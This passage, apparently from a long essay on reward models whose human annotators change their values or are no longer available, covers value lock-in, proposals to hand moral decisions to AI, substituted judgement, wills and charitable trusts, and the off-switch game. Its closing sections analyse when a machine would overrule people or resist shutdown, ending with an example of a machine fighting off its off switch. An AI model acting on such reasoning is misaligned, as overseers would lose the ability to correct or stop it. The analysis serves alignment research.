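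On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed their answers less often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were more evenly split.

The researchers then trained models to predict each participant's choices. They compared 153 participants whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted a lot with 147 whose answers and rules stayed fairly stable. A neural network based on the Bradley–Terry formula had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A language model trained on everyone's pooled answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it made more errors than the neural network in every group. Among the unstable participants, error also rose with the number of questions they had answered since training, for three of the four sessions the researchers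 trained on.

Some of this instability may be noise. Suppose a participant chooses at random, picking patient A 90% of the time. Two of her answers to the same case will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), whether she gives them an hour or two weeks apart. Such noise would not make a model's predictions worse over time, so the rising error suggests that something about the participants was changing.

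Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, but this does not show that their moral views were changing. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the developer should follow the later answers. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues see this as a basic limitation of learning from choices alone.

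A reward model usually loses the order in which a participant made her choices. If she chooses A three times and then B three times, she may have changed her mind, whereas if she alternates, she is probably undecided. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A and B equal scores in both cases. Dated labels would distinguish the two patterns, and a developer could then ask her what happened between the third choice and the fourth. If nobody can ask her, the developer has to pick between her earlier and later choices without knowing why they differ.

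The study covered only days, and its participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence of larger changes over longer periods. Surveys in many countries link people's values to the economic security they had when young, so a society's values change partly because new generations replace old ones. People also tend to care more about emotionally meaningful relationships as they age. Kanwal and Tran add that questions can shape the preferences they are meant to measure. For example, people are more willing to accept a treatment when a doctor gives its survival rate than when she gives the equivalent death rate. Asking annotators to reconsider may therefore change their minds as well as reveal changes that had already happened.

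### How a fixed model can hold people back

A frozen reward model may fall behind people's values, and people who rely on it may also adjust their values to fit it. Value lock-in happens when one period's values become fixed and are hard or impossible to correct later. The term usually refers to whole societies, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a smaller version, in which an AI system keeps one person attached to preferences she would otherwise have given up.

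Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study both scales with a mathematical model of people and their personal AI assistants. V stands for a user's values and M for the assistant's model of them. E stands for the values that would serve the user best in current circumstances. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the changes at each step are:

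- change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
- change in M = λ(V − M)

The user learns from circumstances at rate w, and the assistant updates its model of her at rate λ. The assistant also pulls her towards that model with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though in the equations it measures the assistant's influence over her.

Their results concern assistants that keep learning, so λ is above zero. A frozen reward model corresponds to λ = 0. M then never moves, and V settles where the two pulls cancel out:

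V = (αM + wE) / (α + w)

Suppose M is 0, circumstances have moved E to 1, α is 0.3 and w is 0.1. Then V = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The user's values move a quarter of the way towards those that would suit her and stay there for as long as she uses the assistant. If λ were above zero and E stayed at 1, M would follow V, and V would eventually reach 1.

People can take a long time to catch up when E changes. In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues moved E suddenly and compared two populations. The one with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while the one with α = 0.5 was still far from E when the run ended 120 steps later. The equations imply that the second population would have kept approaching E, but slowly. With the paper's default values for λ and w, the remaining distance eventually halves about every 30 steps at α = 0.1 and about every 90 at α = 0.5. People are permanently kept from reaching E only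 if M is frozen.

If circumstances keep changing at a steady speed v, the user trails behind E by a distance of

v × (α + λ) / (λw)

With v = 0.002, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, she is 0.08 behind, twice as far as she would be without the assistant. If λ falls to 0.01, she is 0.44 behind, and the gap grows without limit as λ approaches zero. She may not notice, because the distance between her values and the assistant's model is only v / λ, which is 0.02 in the first case. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Users judge the assistant by how well it matches them, so they keep using it while both fall behind.

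In another version of the model, people's values partly shape their circumstances, for example through laws. Stronger influence from the assistants then slows change in institutions as well as in users. As λ approaches zero, the long-run speed of change falls to zero for everyone, so society as a whole becomes locked in, not just individuals.

These equations describe a possible mechanism, and nobody has fitted them to the history of real people's values. They also assume that moving towards E is good, but a frozen reward model resists decline as well as improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that circumstances can change for the worse, for instance when human rights protections erode, and that an assistant tied to older values might then protect people.

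### When there are no users

If nobody is left to use the assistants, V drops out of both equations. The assistant has nothing to track, so M stays where it is even if λ is high. E also loses its meaning, because Tomašev and colleagues define it by what helps people solve problems of living together. In the example where V stopped at 0.25, the harm was that a person could not adapt. With no people, that harm cannot occur, and M has no correct position to reach.

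M could still change in two extensions of the model. In the first, the assistant is also drawn towards a fixed set of values chosen by its developers, and without users M would move all the way to those values. In the second, assistants learn from one another, so two assistants left at 0 and 1, with equal influence on each other, would meet at 0.5. M changes in both cases, but nothing makes it follow the changes that would have occurred in the users' values.

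The simulations also cannot show what happens when the annotators have died and their grandchildren use the reward model. The simulated population stays the same throughout, with no births or deaths, so Tomašev and colleagues consider the simulations reasonable only within a generation.

### Fresh labels that repeat old ones

While people remain, the obvious remedy is to collect new labels and retrain, which raises λ. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) explains how this can fail. In its model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity, each using her own imperfect measurements. An AI system combines their beliefs and tells everyone the result. Each person treats the result as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told the system. She becomes more confident and reports her stronger belief, which the system passes on to everyone again.

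The group becomes confident in a false answer if

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

Trust of 1 means giving another's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 people and trust of 0.09 in both directions, multiplying the number of people by the two trust values gives 0.81, and the group finds the truth. With trust of 0.11, the product is 1.21 and the group goes wrong. When the researchers simulated a product of 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value. They note that people usually trust each source less as a group grows, so having many users does not guarantee that the group will go wrong.

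Fast updating helps in Tomašev and colleagues' model because circumstances always influence the user equally strongly. In the model discussed here, the loop inflates everyone's confidence until new measurements have almost no effect. Which model is closer to reality depends on how much a new label reflects the annotator's own experience rather than what chatbots have told her.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small GPT model, each holding an opinion taken from an online debating forum. Another copy summarised the opinions and announced the result, and the others were told to trust it to some degree. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the opinions started in two camps and had nearly converged after 200 rounds. This is weak evidence about people, since every participant was a copy of the same language model following instructions.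 The researchers also examined real conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of ideas in users' messages after new versions were released. In some cases variety rose over time, which they think may be because people learned to use the models in more ways. The hypothesis predicts a drop after a release, but a change in who was using the models could also cause one.

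### A reward model from 1800

Suppose a London company had trained a reward model in 1800, seven years before Parliament banned the slave trade. Its annotators compared answers about debts, manners, religion and slavery. Many of their verdicts would still be useful today, such as those in favour of keeping a promise or comforting a widow. But suppose 80% of the annotators preferred an answer defending slavery to one condemning it. The model would predict their choices well, so testing it on held-out pairs from 1800 would reveal no problem.

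The reward model would preserve the disagreement, because the 80–20 split gives a score gap of ln 4, or about 1.4, between the two answers. But a policy trained on the scores could lose it. When the training objective sets the score against a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score / β). If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the policy gives the defence of slavery about a million times (4^10) as often as the condemnation. Hundreds of thousands of people in Britain had signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792. A policy trained this way would almost never repeat their arguments, although those arguments helped to change the majority's mind.

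In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make questions about changing values testable. They trained 18 language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century, a small and a large one for each century, to stand in for the people of that time. A set of 5,104 questions, covering 19 aspects of morality and outlook, measures each model's values. An AI system then has to keep up with the values of each century, predict those of later ones, or interact with the models without holding back their development.

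Researchers compared retraining the system on each new century's preferences with extrapolating from past changes to predict preferences nobody has expressed yet. If 40% of people rejected a practice in one century and 60% in the next, a straight line predicts 80% for the century after. The line then reaches 100% and an impossible 120%, so it can't stay accurate for long. A more complex method also projects how the rate of change will change.

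On the prediction task, the more complex extrapolation did better than retraining under RLHF (29.5 to 23.3), but retraining did slightly better under DPO (31.7 to 30.1). Straight-line extrapolation did not come first on any task. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also found that DPO beat RLHF in 13 of 15 direct comparisons, and hypothesise that the reward model in RLHF adds biases from its starting weights. That would fit the leanings towards freedom or love that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining.

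The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of moral foresight. The historical models are versions of Llama 3 with further training on old texts, so the one for the 18th century started from a model already trained on text about abolition. Qiu and colleagues say their models reflect historical values only to a limited degree. The scoring also counts closeness to later centuries as progress, so a system that correctly predicted a moral decline would score well for adopting the worse values.

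A language model trained only on texts from before 1800 would avoid the first weakness. Researchers could fit a reward model to verdicts from that period and test whether any method of revising it led it to condemn slavery. But the texts would over-represent people who could write and get published, and few enslaved people could. The model would also have far less text to learn from, and nobody from that period is alive to confirm that its verdicts match their own.

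### Models that revise their own values

A model that can reason might be able to revise its verdicts without new labels. Annotators in 1800 might have condemned an English master who beat his apprentice but approved of a planter who whipped a slave. A model could detect the conflict and check whether any relevant difference justified it, as abolitionists did. The old labels would then contain some of the information needed to correct them. However, a model could also remove the conflict by approving of both men. Consistency alone does not favour either solution, so the model would need another basis for choosing which verdict to give up.

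*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems could become better than people at moral reflection. The essay is a personal guest post for Forethought, a research organisation whose podcast introduces the author as Matthew Adelstein. He wants humanity eventually to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that study moral arguments and change their priorities in response. He argues that almost every past society did terrible things that it considered acceptable, so ours probably does too, and fixing present values would make its mistakes permanent. He adds that people spend little time on moral philosophy and often ignore its conclusions, whereas developers could make AI systems that are more virtuous and intelligent than people and can keep up with very rapid technological change.

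The systems would pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is. If there are no moral facts, they would follow a compromise between the views people would reach after ideal reflection. In one example, half of people would end up wanting the greatest total welfare, 30% would care only about how acts affect particular people, and 20% would count a new life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. The systems would act as if these groups held seats in a parliament in those proportions.

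He sets conditions for the handover. People would first need strong evidence that the systems were not hiding other aims. The systems would have to be good at philosophy, have coherent goals, and be willing to keep changing their values for good reasons. They would also have to prove themselves on lesser decisions, such as running a company, and for a period people would make the important decisions with the systems' advice.

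Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that such systems might arrive at values people find alien by arguing that human values will drift a long way over time unless someone locks them in. He thinks the real choice is between change guided by reflection and change driven by whatever spreads best. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to keep present values without lock-in. It is less persuasive to someone who wants people to keep revising their values themselves, because that person might accept strange conclusions reached by their own reasoning but not the same conclusions from a machine.

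Even a successful handover might not preserve the evaluators' judgement. Systems that discovered moral facts would have little use for the evaluators' verdicts. If there were no such facts, the systems would need to work out what people would conclude after reflection, which the old labels do not show.

### Objections to the handover

People would have to check that the systems were good at moral philosophy before trusting them with it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests. Philosophers can recognise a bad argument, but they disagree about many of the questions that matter most here, so there are no agreed answers to test the systems against. If a system reached a conclusion that most philosophers rejected, it might be a discovery or a clever mistake. Forethought's follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives odds of perhaps 60% that people could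 in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Its author thinks that systems that fell short would probably still be closer to the truth than humans.

He compares a human veto over wise AI systems to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. In chess, though, the result of the game shows who was right, and Carlsen's record is the reason to trust him. Moral decisions have no result that both sides accept as proof. Running a company well would show that a system was competent, but it would be little evidence that the system was right about the interests of wild animals, one of the causes he expects people to neglect.

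A system's habits of reflection also come from training. If annotators had rewarded tidy arguments over awkward counterexamples, the system might revise its values many times and be misled by tidy arguments each time, because the standard it used to assess its conclusions would not have changed. Good reasoning doesn't guarantee concern for people, either. A group of AI systems might conclude after careful thought that each should serve its own interests and cooperate only with others powerful enough to reciprocate.

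Whoever controls a system's training could also grab power by shaping the values the system supposedly reaches through reflection. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an international project, or a rule that leading systems from different companies must agree on a plan before governments act on it. Their agreement would be less reassuring if the systems shared blind spots, which they may well do because companies train on much of the same text.

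He would also like an early handover to be reversible, through a legal process that lets people take back control. He points out that human control risks permanent mistakes too, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. People can use the legal process only if they can recognise that something has gone wrong and have the power to act. By then they may be unable to judge the systems' decisions, and so may not know when to use their legal right to take back control.

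More limited plans would leave the moral decisions to people. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes relying on AI systems to deal with the dangers of powerful AI while humans keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on Bentham's Bulldog's blog, supports something close to the philosopher Toby Ord's Long Reflection, a period in which humanity would think carefully before making irreversible choices. The essay argues that this period need not last centuries, because AI systems could do much of the intellectual work quickly. Both plans would have to be carried out while there are still people who can take part.

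## Whether recorded judgements keep their authority when their authors are absent

A referee's decision has authority because the players have a reason to accept it even when they think she is wrong. A spectator with a better view may judge more accurately but has no such authority. Similarly, a reward model does not gain authority just by correctly predicting its evaluators' verdicts.

### Three roles for annotators

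*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. One is *extension*, in which annotators stand in for designers who have no time to look at every case. Annotators should choose as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any choice they disagree with. The InstructGPT team described its work this way, saying that it was aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences. It tended to reject annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

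Annotators can also provide *evidence* about something the designers may not know. They need expertise if the question is factual, such as the right dose of a drug, and should be a representative sample if it is about what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's early chatbot work in this category because the researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

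Finally, annotators can exercise *authority*, meaning that their verdicts count because of who they are, whether or not those verdicts track an independent standard. Coyne thinks a lone annotator lacks this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to accept its decisions, which would make it a sort of "mini-legislature". One of his examples is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets a developer decide which groups make up the jury, and in what proportions. The example is awkward because a jury would have little independence from a developer who chose its makeup.

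An annotator may choose the polite email to the professor because the company's guidelines favour courtesy (extension), because she used to teach and knows how professors react (evidence), or because the company has asked her to help decide, on the public's behalf, how chatbots should write (authority). The recorded click looks the same in all three roles. Coyne argues that many instructions leave annotators unsure which role they are meant to play. He recommends separate procedures for different questions: extension for a chatbot's tone, evidence for offensiveness and drug doses, and authority for whether a chatbot should take a stand on political controversies.

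He also warns that a company may claim to have deferred to independent annotators when its own staff kept control. The claim makes the company seem less responsible for any harm, although it still bears most of the responsibility. The claim is harder to dispute when nobody can find the annotators.

### What absence does to each role

Coyne writes about annotators who are still at work. The consequences for absent ones are an inference from his account, not part of it.

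An extension needs someone whose judgement it extends. If only the annotators leave, the designers can still read a sample of the scores and correct them. If the designers leave too, nobody can say that a score is not what they meant. The InstructGPT researchers regarded their own preferences as a proxy for OpenAI's, so a later OpenAI researcher could presumably overrule the scores. But suppose she thinks the designers were too fond of apologies. If she leaves the scores alone out of respect for the designers' view, she is treating them as evidence of what the designers thought. If she changes them, the model becomes an extension of her own judgement. Either way, the company still has an overseer, but the original designers can no longer correct the model.

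Recorded judgements keep their authority better when they serve as evidence. A dead doctor's note that a patient is allergic to penicillin is still a good reason not to prescribe it, but nobody can ask the doctor how she knew. English and American courts have traditionally been wary of second-hand statements partly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made them.

Other evidence can sometimes make up for the annotators' absence. If they approved a drug dose in 2026, a later trial can show whether they were right. But no trial can check a verdict about community standards, because the verdict is about how the community reacts. Verdicts from 2026 on offensive words will remain evidence of what offended people then, but over time they will become worse evidence of what currently offends people.

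Authority seems more fragile. A panel that represented the public of 2026 will not represent the public of 2126, and the designers who agreed to accept its decisions will have died. Yet laws routinely outlive the people who made them. In 1944 an English court convicted the medium Helen Duncan under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, which Parliament did not repeal until 1951. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the case to argue that a law's force comes from a rule that today's officials accept, and cannot come from a habit of obeying the people who passed it. Under that rule, Acts of Parliament remain law until Parliament repeals them.

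Recorded judgements can keep their authority after their authors are gone if living people maintain an arrangement that preserves it. A statute or a company's charter could preserve the authority of a panel's recorded verdicts. If no people were left, no officials would remain to accept such an arrangement and no parliament to repeal it.

### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Doctors and families often have to act for patients they cannot ask, who are unconscious or have advanced dementia. In many countries they are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer.

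Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of a 2006 review of 16 studies. Patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and their surrogates, usually relatives, independently guessed their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Median accuracy was 71% in the dementia studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares. In one of those studies, however, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate.

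Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

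Rules like this follow the majority's preference. In one American survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule of refusing treatment for everyone would be right for about 983 of them and wrong for the other 328, however often doctors applied it.

A more personal method might serve those 328 people better. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose training a language model on a patient's own emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. Doctors could then question this "digital psychological twin" about treatments. The paper opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Most women of her age and background might refuse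 further tube feeding, but her own writing might suggest she would have accepted it.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, has since tested a simpler approach. It describes three models that predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and the third added more about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three did better than the participants' partners. None learned from a patient's emails or posts, so the study is only a partial test of the proposal.

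Nobody can test a predictor of patient preferences on the patients it is meant for. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that doctors cannot ask a patient who dies whether the decision was right, and that illness may have changed the views of one who recovers. Researchers therefore have to rely on what people say about imagined situations while they can still answer, and assume that a method that works for them will also work for patients who can't. A developer who uses a reward model after its evaluators have gone makes the same kind of assumption.

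### Why a correct prediction is not consent

Some critics would object even to a perfectly accurate predictor of patients' preferences. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) gives two reasons for preferring an advance directive, a document in which a patient sets out how she wants doctors to treat her if she cannot decide. A directive is usually better evidence than a prediction, because the patient formed and expressed the preference herself. Making a directive is also an act, and the paper quotes the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A correct prediction that a patient would consent to an operation is not consent, just as a correct prediction that two people would agree to marry does not make them married.

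Defenders of predictors can reply that an unconscious patient cannot consent anyway, so the prediction takes nothing away from her. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthetists and internists, distinguishes two ideas of autonomy. If autonomy means that the patient makes the decision herself, neither a predictor nor a relative's guess supports it. If it means that the decision fits her preferences, a more accurate predictor helps. The objection is therefore a good reason to put advance directives first, but not to prefer a relative's guess to a machine's.

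Relatives have a different advantage: the patient or the law has given them the decision. They can ask the doctor about a treatment nobody had mentioned, change their minds when they hear the answer, and explain themselves to the rest of the family. A patient could also give a predictor some of this authority. In their original proposal, Earp and colleagues want people to say in advance whether doctors may use a predictor, what data it may draw on, and how much weight it should have against relatives' opinions. The patient would approve a method without knowing its results, much as she does when she names her sister to decide for her. Many people might give this approval, since the paper cites a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning how often surrogates don't know a patient's preferences.

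An annotator who tells a company which of two emails is better has usually not agreed that her answers should govern how AI agents treat each other a century later. A representative panel's record would be more like a directive if the panel knew that its verdicts would be binding, and on what kinds of question. Even then, the record would have authority only over the kinds of question the panel had agreed to decide.

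People may not follow even a clear directive. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) covers a survey in which 5,965 people considered what surrogates should choose for imagined patients. The table shows how often they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

| Patient's instructions | Patients without dementia | Patients with dementia |
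|---|---|---|
| Directive requesting treatment | 66.3% | 41.0% |
| No directive | 38.9% | 15.6% |
| Directive requesting comfort care only | 14.4% | 7.6% |

Directives influenced the respondents, but when a patient with dementia had requested treatment, most recommendations went against the request. Some respondents may have thought that the patient had not foreseen what dementia would be like. Others may have considered life with dementia less worth saving. A living interpreter free to correct for what the patient did not foresee is also free to replace the patient's values with her own. A system that applied directives mechanically would prevent that replacement but could not correct for what the patient did not foresee.

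### Wills and charitable trusts

The law of wills distinguishes more sharply between an accurate record of someone's wishes and an authoritative one. In England, a will normally has to be in writing and signed in front of two witnesses. Suppose a widow's valid will leaves her house to her son, but she also left an unwitnessed letter saying she has changed her mind and wants her daughter to have it. The son still gets the house, however clearly the letter shows what she wanted, and a perfect prediction of her wishes would not change that either.

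A will works only because living people carry it out. An executor distributes the property, and a court settles disputes. The living also limit what the dead can control. English courts can take money from the chosen heirs to support a dependant who was left too little, and a private trust can generally last no longer than 125 years.

Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, so their purposes sometimes become impossible to carry out. Courts then redirect the money under a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 for books, newspapers and speeches that would turn the public against slavery. By the time the Massachusetts court decided the case in 1867, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. The judges had to decide whether Jackson had a broader charitable aim or had cared only about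 the campaign against slavery, in which case the gift would fail.

Jackson's trustees disagreed about what the broader aim of his trust required. William Lloyd Garrison wanted to pay for the education of freed people, while Wendell Phillips wanted to support a newspaper campaigning for their right to vote. Both men had known Jackson well, and there may have been no fact about which proposal he would have chosen. The court chose education. A reward model trained on Jackson's judgements could have scored the two proposals, but a higher score would not have given anyone the authority to spend the money. Someone also had to recognise that the trust's original purpose had been achieved and bring the question to court.

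American courts have been reluctant to redirect a gift just because the money would do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares to help the needy and support other charities in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. Their value grew from roughly $10 million to more than $300 million, and the foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. A California court refused in 1986 because it was still possible to spend the money in Marin. English law gives more weight to the present and requires courts to consider current social and economic conditions together with the spirit of the original gift. A machine that redirected gifts on this basis would need reliable information about those conditions and a mandate from someone to act on it.

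### Old laws and new cases

Judges face a similar choice with old legal texts. Canada's constitution of 1867 provided for the appointment of "qualified persons" to the Senate. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada held that women did not qualify, since they could not hold public office in 1867. This was a fixed reading, in which words keep the meaning they had when the text was adopted. A year later the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, reversed the decision and compared the constitution to a living tree, a phrase that became a motto for evolving readings.

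Many modern defenders of fixed readings would say the Canadian judges confused what "persons" meant in 1867 with whom people then expected it to cover. The distinction matters for reward models because labels record expectations. A model trained on Canadians' verdicts from 1867 would probably have scored women as unqualified, and neither side in the modern debate would treat that score as decisive.

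Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, thinks that AI models closely resemble judges. Judges look for patterns in earlier decisions and extend them to new cases, as models do with training data. When several ways of extending the pattern fit equally well, a judge chooses on grounds such as justice or policy, and her stated reasons guide later judges. Precedent can oblige her to follow a decision she disagrees with, but courts sometimes overturn their own precedents, as the US Supreme Court did on abortion in 2022.

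The resemblance is weaker for a frozen reward model, which extends past verdicts but gives later readers only a score, with no reasons to examine. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, finds the same gap in the labels, which do not show why an annotator let one principle prevail over another. Razeghi notes that legal systems accept such discretion only if it is structured, reviewable and justified, and recommends recording why one principle prevailed. This record would outlast the annotators and help a later reviewer find mistakes, provided there is a reviewer with the power to correct them.

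Razeghi adds that fixed pairs of answers leave out some ways a system can apply its principles. A chatbot could respond to the student's request by asking what actually caused the delay. If both recorded answers are finished drafts, the annotator's choice between them does not show whether she would have preferred that question.

Some people doubt that the dead should have any authority over the living. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in just under 19 years, and argued that every constitution and law should expire after that time. The usual answer is that the living can amend or repeal what they inherit. Defenders of fixed readings also rely on this answer when they say that judges should leave old meanings alone because changing the law is the job of elected legislators. Without legislators, a fixed reading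 would lose this justification, because nobody could make the changes that judges declined to make. An evolving reading would be no better off, because a machine that updated the text would have no living public to authorise its changes.

### When someone displaces the overseers

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave, and that covers a related situation. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, and gives its own official processes the final say on safety. It says this authority comes from the laws and norms that make it responsible for Claude, not from any special wisdom, so the claim does not depend on Anthropic being more accurate than Claude.

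Anthropic wants Claude to withdraw its help and become safely passive if it has strong evidence that someone has displaced its legitimate overseers, for example by stealing its weights or training it without authorisation. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. Claude may have learned a great deal about what its overseers value, and it could try to carry on in their spirit, as Garrison and Phillips each wanted to do for Jackson, but under these instructions that knowledge does not entitle it to take their place.

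Passivity is a sensible response when an AI system is stolen, since helping the thief could be dangerous and the rightful overseers may regain control. It is harder to defend if the overseers have died and nobody will replace them, because the system would wait forever. Stopping can also do harm, for instance if the system is running a hospital's ventilators. The law gives an executor limited powers to complete a dead person's unfinished business. Developers could give an AI system similarly limited powers, but they would have to define those powers while they still had the authority to grant them.

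## Systems that refer to the evaluators instead of a record

A frozen reward model judges by the evaluators' past verdicts. In some other designs, the standard is what the evaluators want, or would want after more thought, and their recorded choices are only evidence of it. If an annotator rewarded an invented excuse because she didn't notice it was invented, her choice was misleading evidence, and she can correct it while she is available. After she leaves, the system's behavior depends on how its design refers to her.

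### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a machine serves a person's goals without knowing exactly what they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives three principles for such a machine. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

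Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a machine like this would let a person turn it off. The machine is considering an act, such as booking a hotel. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Suppose the act is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The machine's options have these expected values:

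- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for an informed, rational person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because she blocks the act only when it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational person's decision is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the act might be either good or bad for her. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If the probability that the act is good rises to 0.95, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5.

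The result holds only if her answer depends on what the act is worth to her. If she allows half of all proposals at random, waiting yields 1 and acting yields 2, so the machine does better to act. If she has gone and nobody can approve the proposal, waiting yields nothing, so the machine acts. Treating silence as approval would make waiting worth 2, no better than acting. If the probabilities were reversed, acting would be worth −2 and the machine would switch itself off. Her absence therefore removes the machine's reason to wait and leaves it to follow its own best guess, rather than making it more cautious.

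A person who is present but unable to judge has a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose a person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the machine should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the machine is. A machine that is 95% sure an act is good should then overrule anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

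Interrupting the person can also reduce the payoff from asking. If it reduces the payoff by 1, waiting in the original example is worth 5, and if it reduces the payoff by more than 4, the machine would not ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies such reductions with people of limited rationality, and finds that the machine will leave its off-switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

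The advantage of waiting for the user's answer can be very small. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant estimates that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value in between equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Waiting is worth 40.5, because she would accept with probability 0.9 and gain 45 on average if she did. The advantage disappears if the assistant mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, about 1.2% of the time.

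Neth also doubts that a machine would always value her answer. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. But exact updating takes more computation than a realistic machine can do. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can also have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it.

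When the person has gone, a developer could use a frozen reward model in her place. If the model judges acts correctly 80% of the time, consulting it is worth 6 − 10 × 0.2 = 4, which is better than acting blindly. But a machine that can run the reward model itself doesn't need to wait for the verdict or keep a switch. If the verdict is favourable, the probability that the act is good rises from 0.6 to about 0.86, and the machine acts. The reward model gives the machine information but can't stop it if both are wrong.

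### Fully updated deference

A system that defers to its evaluators because they have information it lacks could acquire that information and then stop deferring. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem through the example of a machine that has gone badly wrong and considers only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, so the machine rules out blue. Letting her switch it off may be better than guessing between the other two theories, since people would then pursue what they really want. But it would do better still to resist, find out whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and fill the universe with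 whichever it is.

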